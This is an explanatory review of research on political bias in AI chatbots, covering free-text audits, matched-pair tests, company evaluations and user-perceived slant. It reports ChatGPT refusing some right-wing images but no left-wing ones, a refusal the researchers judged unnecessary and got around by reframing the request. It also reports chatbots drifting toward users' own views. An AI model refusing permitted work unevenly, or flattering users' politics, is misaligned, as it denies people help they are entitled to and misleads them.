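A tendency to say yes or no could also explain part of the gap. A model that supports most requests for action will resemble the parties that vote for most motions, while one that rejects most proposals will resemble those that defend the status quo. Barmettler could distinguish this tendency from ideology by looking at progressive and conservative proposals separately. The same check on the parliamentary motions would show whether the models support left-wing requests in particular or requests in general.

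Memory would also affect the two studies differently. A model may well have read how Switzerland voted on a national ban or a climate law, but it is much less likely to have learned the result of the vote on one Norwegian motion among ten thousand. If GPT-5.4 partly repeated known results, its agreement with the centre is weak evidence of how it would judge an unfamiliar proposal. The models may also have changed between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4. Giving GPT-5.4 the Dutch motions and GPT-4o mini the Swiss booklets would separate that change from the effect of the text.

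## Audits of free-text answers

In an audit of free-text answers, researchers ask a model open-ended questions and label each answer by whether it gives only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both.

Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire because the model can qualify a claim, present both sides or decline to take one. But someone still has to decide which arguments count as left-wing, and the label "both" doesn't show how much of the answer each side got. Most audits also ask each question in a new conversation, without any information about the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) instead sent chatbots increasingly forceful messages about abortion. Two judges scored the replies from 0 to 10, where 5 meant acknowledging the user's view without taking sides. With strongly conservative users, Claude's replies scored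 5 for the first three messages but moved toward the user's side after the last, to 2.97, a shift that an audit of first replies would have missed.

### The Washington Post test

Schaul's June 2026 test for the Washington Post used 30 questions from a Dartmouth and Stanford study in which people rated the slant of chatbots' answers. Schaul told the six models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. The Post then labelled the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both.

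OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which powered the main free version of ChatGPT, had the most one-sided results, with only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

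With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's 80% represents 24 answers. Of the other six, five gave both sides and one gave only the right's. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to be due to chance in a few answers. But Arya, Claude and Grok are within three answers of one another, so their order means little.

The choice of questions also affects the results. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the American economy, so its answer counted as more balanced than the others under the Post's labels. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a chatbot could defend them only by treating facts or basic rights as matters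 of opinion.

### Rerunning the test with other instructions

One critic of the article repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar to the published ones (Claude's left-only share was 38.0%). The critic then removed the word limit, and after that the whole system prompt. Finally, the critic took the answers given without a system prompt and excluded questions on which one side had little support.

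| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last version, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers, almost the reverse of the Post's result.

The word limit's effect is easy to understand, since one sentence for each side can use up 30 words. Removing the other instructions lowered GPT-5.5's share by a further 28 points, which is more surprising because none of them mentions politics. The critic tested the instructions separately, and one of the most influential seemed to be the request not to "give the essay a title". Essays often argue for one side, so the word "essay" may have encouraged the model to do the same. Versions of the instruction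 without that word pointed in the same direction, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The critic considers the 30-word limit artificial. Few users set one, and the version without a system prompt is probably closer to what they see. But a tight limit does show which arguments a model keeps when it can't include everything, and GPT-5.5 mostly kept the left's. The 80% figure reflects that selection, while the 34% figure is how often the model leaves out the right when it has room for both sides.

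### Which questions deserve two sides?

The final fall, from 34.0% to 15.8%, came from removing questions, without collecting any new answers. The Post had labelled as right-leaning some positions that most conservatives would reject, such as that America needs authoritarianism or that the government should ban labour unions, but a model that argues against authoritarianism is not showing left-wing bias. To limit the test to live disputes between the parties, the critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

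The filter accounts for a large part of the final result. The percentages fit 150 answers before the filter and 95 after it, which would be 30 and 19 questions, each asked five times. If those counts are right, the number of left-only answers fell from 51 to 15, so 36 came from the 11 excluded questions. About 65% of the answers to the excluded questions were left-only, compared with 16% of the answers to the remaining questions.

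The 30% threshold is also a matter of judgement, and a threshold of 20% or 40% could leave a different set of questions. Opinion on the remaining questions can still be lopsided. If 30% of Republicans and no Democrats supported a position, the question could stay in, although only about 15% of the two parties' supporters combined would hold that view. The filter could also exclude a policy that a government was pursuing because few of its own voters supported it. The filter makes sense for measuring unfairness between the parties, but the 15.8% applies only to the questions that pass it.

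### Scoring the same answers more strictly

The critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers on two stricter scales to catch those that mention both sides but favour one. The first scale covered whether an answer preferred the left's arguments or gave the right's no substantive consideration. On that scale, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% gave the right's arguments no substantive consideration.

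The second scale rated each answer's overall leaning, including its evidence, framing, hedges and final recommendation. It was added partly because some of the Post's questions were loaded. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many conservatives would also choose academic freedom, so an answer that favours it could be centrist. On this scale, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, including 10.5% that were solidly left. For Claude, 15.8% were centre-left, none were further left, and 81.1% were even-handed.

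These percentages also fit the 95 answers that remained after the filter. If they were calculated from those answers, at least half of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left without being left-only. The Post exaggerated how often the model leaves out the right's arguments under ordinary conditions, but the rerun does not show that the model's answers are neutral.

The simple labels are better supported than the stricter scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched 178 of the Post's 180, and the critic agreed with all 30 of the labels it checked blind. On the stricter scales, the two model judges scored each other's work and the critic reviewed a random sample. None of these checks establishes where the political centre is. The judges come from the same two companies as the models they scored. If a judge misplaces the centre in the same way as a model, it will rate that model's slanted answers as neutral,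 so agreement between the judges can't rule out this error.

### Essays, images and refusals

Another way to audit free text is to compare a model's ordinary writing with what it writes from left-wing and right-wing perspectives. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) did this with GPT-4 on 19 themes from a Pew Research Center political quiz, including government size, offensive speech and military power. For each theme, GPT-4 wrote 20 one-paragraph opinion essays from a "general perspective", 20 from a left-wing perspective and 20 from a right-wing one. A separate language model then compared the meaning of each general essay with that of every left-wing and right-wing essay on the same theme, which gave 400 comparisons per theme for each side.

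Across the 19 themes, the general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 and to the right-wing essays on four, with two ties. The left-wing match was clearest on government size and offensive speech, and the right-wing match was clearest on American military supremacy and American superiority. On four themes, the difference was 0.01 or less on the similarity index and not statistically significant.

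GPT-4 was instructed to defend a point of view, so the test shows which side it tends toward when it has to argue, not whether it would give both sides if asked an open question. The comparison also depends on how well GPT-4 imitates each side. If it wrote fair left-wing essays and crude right-wing ones, a moderate general essay would look more like the left-wing essays.

Motoki and colleagues repeated the comparison with images from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and the lean was stronger. GPT-4 rated the general images as more similar to the left-wing images than to the right-wing ones, by an average of 24 points out of 100. Google's Gemini compared the written descriptions used to guide DALL-E and found a gap of 26 points. On government size, the general and left-wing images were colourful scenes of a government in harmony with its people. The right-wing image was black and white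 and suggested an oppressive government ruling a poor population. This could be a caricature of the right, or an attempt to show how the right sees big government. The main test used only one image for each perspective on a theme, so a single odd image could have a large effect.

ChatGPT also refused to make three of the right-wing images, on racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people, citing the risk of spreading "stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". It refused no left-wing images. The researchers got around the refusals by asking for a "moderate right-wing perspective", or for a scene in which a researcher orders the image. They found nothing offensive in the images from these invented scenes, which suggests that the refusals were unnecessary, although these may not be the images that ChatGPT had refused to make. The image tests took place in January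 and February 2024, so they are evidence of one-sided refusal at that time, not in current models.

### Writing requests from real users

Political questions that researchers invent may not resemble what people ask chatbots, so *IssueBench* draws on 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", leaving users' spelling mistakes in. Each issue has neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every issue, version and template gives 2.49 million prompts, and the researchers sent 636,000 of these to each of ten models. A model judge sorted the responses into five categories, from only positive to only negative, or marked them as refusals.

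On the neutral requests, at least half of GPT-4o mini's texts fell into the same category for 180 of the 212 issues. This default was neutral on 69 issues and positive or negative on 111. Some of the one-sided defaults are uncontroversial, such as writing negatively about domestic violence or the Holocaust. The model was reliably neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide American opinion.

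On 75 of the 111 issues with a one-sided default, the typical text mostly took one side and briefly mentioned the other. Under the Post's labels, many such texts could have counted as giving both sides, whereas *IssueBench* classifies them as leaning to one side.

Users could usually get the position they asked for. GPT-4o mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when asked for them and consistently negative texts on 197, but it often added unrequested points from the other side. Across the ten models, the more often a model answered neutral prompts on an issue with purely positive texts, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.58). A default lean can therefore also affect people who ask for the opposite view.

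The researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. They scored each model from −1 to +1 on each issue by subtracting the share of its texts against a position from the share in favour, and scored voters' answers the same way. The models' scores differed from Democratic voters' by 0.27 on average, and from Republican voters' by 0.77. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5.

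In the published version of the study, the number of issues on which the models were more extreme than either party's voters fell from 10 to 8. However, this measure of extremity partly reflects consistency, since a model that wrote a mildly favourable text every time would score +1, the same as an electorate with no opponents. The voters were volunteers on the website iSideWith and may not represent either party well.

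The ten models had nearly the same defaults on most issues. The clearest differences were on Chinese politics, where the two Chinese model families wrote less critically than the others. The similarity fits the online-discourse hypothesis, because companies train their models on overlapping text from the web. But the companies also use similar methods to train the models as assistants, which could produce the same pattern.

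### News summaries

The lean is much smaller when a model works from a text the user supplies. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, selected 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets all reported. They had four models write a neutral summary of each centrist report, then measured how closely the summary resembled the left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the same event.

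Most summaries were about equally similar to the left-leaning and right-leaning reports. Gemini's summaries were slightly closer to the right-leaning reports than the other three models' summaries were. The largest average difference, between Gemini and GPT-4o mini, was only 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o mini's summaries leaned slightly left but did not differ significantly from DeepSeek's or Qwen's. The study contradicts itself on whether the better summaries were closer to the left-leaning or right-leaning reports, so that part of the analysis is not usable.

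The summaries could still be slanted despite these small differences. The method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two reports on the same event share most of their facts and vocabulary even when their politics differ. A loaded word that matters to a reader could therefore barely change the score. A summary might also be closer to one side only because the centrist report it was based on was closer to that side. Comparing the original reports with both sides would show how much of the difference came from the model.

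### How much room each side gets

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured the emphasis in answers, which a label such as "both" does not capture. They collected 6,645 answers from eight models, including GPT-4o, to 28 questions such as whether to abolish capital punishment. For each question, a professional debater had listed the main arguments on both sides. A model judge recorded which arguments an answer made and which it raised only to reject. The judge agreed with two human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

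The researchers then calculated how many of the listed arguments each answer included, which arguments remained when the limit fell from 200 words to 50, and what share of the words each argument received. An answer can include both sides but give them unequal space. For example, a 200-word answer about taxing the rich might contain 70 words (35%) of arguments in favour and 30 words (15%) of arguments against, with the rest going to introductions, transitions and conclusions. If 20 of the 30 opposing words only set up a rebuttal, 10 words remain to make the opponents' case.

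By all three measures, every model leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones. The lists contained slightly more left-wing and libertarian arguments, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also compared each model with the score it would get by treating every argument equally. The economic result is less certain than the social one because it is based on only nine topics. The lean varied between answers. In one reply about capital punishment, for example, Grok 4 raised arguments for abolition but dismissed them.

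The results under short word limits suggest that the Post's test detected a real tendency, even if its 80% figure doesn't describe ordinary answers. They also show why Gemini's 93% doesn't establish that it is neutral, since that figure measures only whether both sides appear. Equal space wouldn't establish neutrality either, because an answer can give each side 100 words and still end by recommending higher taxes.

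## Matched requests from opposite sides, and the companies' own tests

Every audit of free-text answers requires someone to decide what a balanced answer looks like, and a few such decisions changed GPT-5.5's results a lot in the rerun of the Washington Post's test. Matched pairs avoid part of this problem. A researcher sends a model two requests that differ only in their political side and checks whether it treats them alike, without having to decide how long, critical or confident a neutral answer should be.

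### One pair, scored by hand

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and, in the same words, to criticise Christianity (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*). They treat Islam as the left-coded topic in American politics and Christianity as the right-coded one.

The reply on Christianity listed ten kinds of harm, including the cover-up of sexual abuse, colonialism and the persecution of dissenters. The reply on Islam opened with a refusal to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and then gave five shorter points. Most of these blamed laws, extremist movements or particular readings of religious texts, while the reply on Christianity often blamed the religion itself or its teachings. Both replies included a warning against condemning all believers.

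Phan and colleagues use a model to grade such replies for helpfulness and rhetoric, each on a three-level scale. Their published percentages are consistent with levels worth 0, 50 and 100. Each reply gets its own helpfulness grade. The reply on Christianity did what the user asked and gets 100, and the reply on Islam did part of it and gets 50, so the average is 75. The pair gets a single grade for rhetoric. The replies differ in how much they criticize and whom they blame, which could justify "frequent bias", worth 0, although a lenient reader might call the bias slight and give 50.

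Two ten-point lists would have passed, and so would two cautious five-point lists, so a model can pass by treating both sides equally badly. It can also pass while leaning to one side itself. In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o mini usually wrote for whichever side the user requested, but on many issues it took one side when the user hadn't requested any.

### OpenAI's scores for single answers

OpenAI and Anthropic published political bias tests in autumn 2025, a few months after President Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in government. According to Schaul, the order required AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply. A "neutral" model could be one that offers no opinions or one that treats both sides alike. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's test in the context of the administration's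 campaign against "woke" AI.

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published in the month of the order, argued that most users never ask ChatGPT to pick an option on a political compass, and promised tests closer to everyday use. In October, OpenAI followed with a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions come in five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On the Mexican border, the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military is not securing the border.

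OpenAI used GPT-5, in its "thinking" mode, to check each answer for the five kinds of bias described earlier and score it from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. If that reduction applies to the worst-case scores, they would fall to roughly 0.10 and 0.075. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. The bias was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's anger. Refusals were rare.

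In every family of models the company tested, charged liberal questions pulled the answers further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. This bears directly on the left lean, and the company had little reason to exaggerate it. The comparison is close to a matched one, but the questions are not exact opposites. On the border, the liberal question accuses the government of racism, while the conservative one proposes a military operation, so part of the difference in the answers may come from the questions themselves.

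The technology journalist Edwards raises a broader objection in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025), pointing out that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that its categories target behaviours such as voicing opinions and amplifying a user's emotional language. A model could stop doing both and still help one side more than the other, and scoring each answer separately would not reveal this. OpenAI also built the test partly for use in training, and training a model toward a test should improve its score.

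OpenAI has published little since. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August system card for the models behind ChatGPT, covers harmful content, mental health, hallucinations and several other risks, but has no test of political bias. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterm elections, refers readers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

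### How 0.01% and 80% can both be right

OpenAI also applied its scoring to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That looks impossible to reconcile with an audit in which 80% of the answers gave only the left's arguments. But OpenAI's figure counts every response, including recipes, translations and computer code:

biased share of all responses = political share of all responses × biased share of political responses

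If one in 100 responses concerned politics, an overall bias rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. If only one in 1,000 did, 10% would be. OpenAI partly attributes the low rate to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

This explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If 80% of political answers were biased, they could make up no more than one in 8,000 of all responses. At the 34% that GPT-5.5 scored in the rerun without a system prompt, the limit would be about one in 3,400. Political questions may well be more common than that.

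The remaining gap could come from the questions and the threshold for counting an answer. The Post used contested policy questions, whereas OpenAI says typical users ask neutral or mildly slanted ones. The Post also counted any answer that gave only one side's arguments. OpenAI does not state what score an answer needs before it "exhibits signs" of bias. Since even its reference answers score above zero, the threshold is presumably above zero, and a higher threshold would lower the rate.

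OpenAI has another explanation for high rates in outside tests. In October 2026, researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, and it chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the test used the API and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's traffic at scale, so outsiders cannot check the 0.01% figure in the same way.

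Even if the figure is correct, it would not cover cases where ChatGPT helps one political side more than the other. It could also still mean many biased answers, since 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000.

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic does compare the two sides. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. According to the technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the pairs combine 150 topics with nine common types of task, including persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories.

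Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge. It scored each pair of replies on whether they had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. It also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the tested model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
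| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

If the score is the share of pairs that passed, GPT-5 failed on about 150 of the 1,350 pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 70. The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-5, which had no system prompt and ran at a low reasoning setting, while Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed. Anthropic says such instructions can make a substantial difference. When Phan and colleagues later ran the same test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90%.

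The scores also don't show which party a model favors. A pair fails whether the Democratic or the Republican request gets the weaker reply, so GPT-5's 89% is evidence of some unequal treatment but not of a lean to the left. A model with a high score may still leave out opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its replies, and Grok 4 in 34%.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. That is a drop from about 69 failures to 23 on 1,350 pairs. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests to persuade the user and from humorous stories with a political point. A Claude model still judges the answers, and with so few failures left, the test can barely measure further progress.

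### Rhetoric and help in 50 pairs of topics

GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test, but its results on the Center for AI Safety's test were very different. For the latter, Phan and colleagues paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They used five forms of request, from "Argue that" to "Tell me how", and asked the model to call each topic good, bad, right or wrong. This produced 1,000 pairs of requests (50 × 5 × 4).

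The judge compared the rhetoric of each pair using a list of 38 techniques, including loaded words, doubts about only one side's claims, and uneven verbs, such as "claimed" for one side and "noted" for the other. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on this measure, which the researchers call sentiment consistency. It scored lowest, at 27.0%, when the request ended with "Don't hold back!"

The 38.0% is an average score, not the share of pairs that were free of bias, because a slightly unbalanced pair gets half marks. The same score could come from 38 balanced pairs and 62 badly unbalanced ones in every 100, or from 76 slightly unbalanced pairs and 24 badly unbalanced ones. Like Anthropic's score, it measures how much two replies differ, not which side benefited. The example on religion favours the left-coded topic, but the average alone does not show how typical that is.

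GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% on the other measure, helpfulness consistency. The name is somewhat misleading, because the score measures how helpful the model was overall, not how equally it helped the two sides. The judge grades each reply separately, and the score is the average. A model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would therefore score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with every request.

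The researchers tested older OpenAI models as well, which allows a rough outside check on the company's claims about GPT-5.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| o3 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

GPT-5's rhetoric was more balanced than GPT-4o's or o3's, which is consistent with OpenAI's own test. The two tests rank the older models differently, since OpenAI's worst-case score was higher for o3 than for GPT-4o. The three later models in the table all had less balanced rhetoric than GPT-5, so the improvement in 2025 did not begin a steady trend.

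### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues also tried to remove the asymmetry by training Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. They wrote the prompts on about 500 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, keeping only those with a clear left-right divide.

Half of the prompts were instructions to explain how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. A judge rewarded direct answers and penalised hedging and refusals. A model trained only on these prompts could learn to write propaganda for anyone who wanted it. The other half were open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one reply with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Gemini then rated where the model's reply fell between the two, from 1 (left) to 5 (right).

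The reward for an open request multiplies two numbers:

reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

A reply at the midpoint gets 4 points for balance, a mildly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. A substantive reply gets 3 points for helpfulness, a fence-sitting one 1 and a broken one 0. Multiplying the two scores gives 12 for a balanced, substantive reply, 6 for a substantive reply with a mild slant, and only 4 for a balanced but fence-sitting reply, so the model cannot score well by avoiding the subject.

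Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best existing model in the comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. One of the test's five request forms has the same wording as the training prompts, but the gains on rhetoric were similar for most of the other forms. Qwen's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, which uses very different requests.

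A system prompt had a different effect, making Claude more balanced mainly by making it more guarded. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its app, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

After training, Qwen treated the two sides much more alike, but its own policy preferences were still clearly on the Democratic side. Phan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of American policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at −11.6 and Ted Cruz at +10.6. Qwen moved from −8.1 before training to −5.0 after it, while GPT-5.5 was at −8.0. The scale is approximate because the politicians' positions come from a language model's simulation of their views.

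About 1,000 prompts changed Qwen's behaviour considerably without any change to its pretraining text. A company can evidently reduce such asymmetries late in training, whether they came from online writing or from its own earlier choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to reduce the asymmetries than about whether online discourse caused them.

The training also gives up the main advantage of matched pairs, which is that nobody has to define a midpoint. It scores each reply to an open request by its distance from a midpoint set by Gemini's left-wing and right-wing replies. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit any asymmetry between those two replies. They chose Gemini after checking four models, of which GPT-5.5 was the least suitable. In 55.4% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left-wing and right-wing versions were hard or impossible to tell apart.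 It also refused or reversed the slant in 1.9% of the right-wing requests, mostly on race and identity, and in none of the left-wing ones. With about 500 topics, that is only around ten replies.

### Equivalent topics, equal evidence

How well a matched pair tests for bias depends on how comparable its two requests are. Gun control and Second Amendment rights are nearly two sides of one dispute. But the 50 pairs also match systemic racism with rugged individualism. The left opposes systemic racism rather than defending it, so a request to argue that it is good isn't equivalent to a request to praise individualism. A fair-minded writer might well hesitate over the first request and not the second.

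But bad matches cannot explain most of GPT-5.5's low score. If ten of the 50 pairs were so poorly matched that every model got zero on them, a model could still score 80%. The trained Qwen model scored 61.5% on the same topics. This objection applies less to Anthropic's pairs because both requests in each pair concern the same issue.

Two positions on the same issue can have unequal amounts of evidence, a harder problem that pairing them does not solve. Veganism and the carnivore diet are another of the 50 pairs, and researchers have studied vegan diets far more than all-meat ones. A model that lists the evidence for each should give a longer and more confident answer about veganism. A judge looking for unequal hedging could count that as bias, but if the model hid the difference in evidence, its answers would be symmetrical and misleading.

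In their list of techniques, Phan and colleagues condemn both "asymmetric skepticism", which means demanding more proof from one side, and "false balance", which means giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. These rules can conflict, so a judge must first decide how strong the evidence is. The researchers reply that their training affects only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings, not consensus positions. None of their three further tests, on the value of lives, even-handed help and policy preferences, measures factual accuracy.

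Anthropic similarly limits the demand for symmetry. It wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate on every topic. Someone must still decide which questions are settled, just as the critic of the Post's test had to decide which questions deserved two sides. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position. They suggest that developers who want to adjust a model's policy preferences could use the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates and makes recommendations.

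### Who judges the judge?

All three tests depend on model judges. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, but two judges will often agree by chance when most pairs pass. If each judge passed nine pairs in ten at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The reported rate is only 10 percentage points above that.

The two graders also disagreed systematically. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one reply was clearly more persuasive or better supported, even though both were helpful. Llama 4's 66% therefore depends partly on how strict a standard of even-handedness Claude applied.

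In the Center for AI Safety's results, the ranking of the leading models depends on which model is the judge. The main results use GPT-5.5. Four judges scored six leading models, and GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the two measures when it was the judge, but came fourth when the judge was Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek. The margins at the top were small, so this is not necessarily favouritism, but it makes the order of the leading models unreliable. The trained Qwen model came first under all four judges, although its sentiment consistency ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek as the judge to 61.5% with GPT-5.5.

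Using people instead of models to rate the answers would still leave disagreements. In a similar paired test, Anthropic's human raters agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

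## What users see: perceived slant, memory and live web sources

In many tests of open-ended answers, AI models score the answers, and they may not place the political centre where voters would. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) instead had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Stanford's business school). The Washington Post later reused the questions.

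In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, people's ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

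One of the answers, from an Alibaba model, was in favor of abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer contained no mention of victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, and people found them better and less slanted. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. Since a single instruction had this effect, the models must already have had access to arguments from both sides. A lack of conservative arguments in the training text therefore does not explain why their usual answers leaned left.

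### What readers' ratings can establish

Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left lean, so the result can't just come from Republicans labelling whatever they disagreed with as left-wing. The ratings are good evidence that the answers look left-leaning to the American public, which is what matters for whether people trust a chatbot.

Readers' perceptions of slant are weaker evidence about whether an answer is fair. Readers may take an accurate statement for a partisan one, and Harrison quotes Hall's suggestion that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" could come across as bias. Westwood and colleagues think this explains little of their result, because most of their questions depend on values, which facts cannot settle. Readers also can't notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard, and cautious phrasing may make an answer sound neutral without changing which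 side it favours.

Ratings also go out of date. *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later round by the same researchers, covering the major models released by late summer 2025. This time Americans rated Grok, not OpenAI's models, as the most left-wing.

### ChatGPT with memory on and off

Those raters judged answers that were not personalized to any user. Because ChatGPT has memory, it can give two people different answers to the same question. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy measured this in the accounts of 160 users between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

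Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others were requests for voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

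The repeated answers are necessary because ChatGPT never answers a question in exactly the same way twice. Suppose the ratings of two answers with the same memory setting differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.6. Someone who had collected only one of each would attribute the whole 0.6 to memory, although most of it is ordinary variation. The researchers therefore subtract that variation:

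memory effect = average gap between answers with different settings − average gap between answers with the same setting

The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure measures only the size of the difference, so the researchers calculated the direction separately. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, or about 0.08 points. That is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point and the others staying the same. The evidence for the direction (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001).

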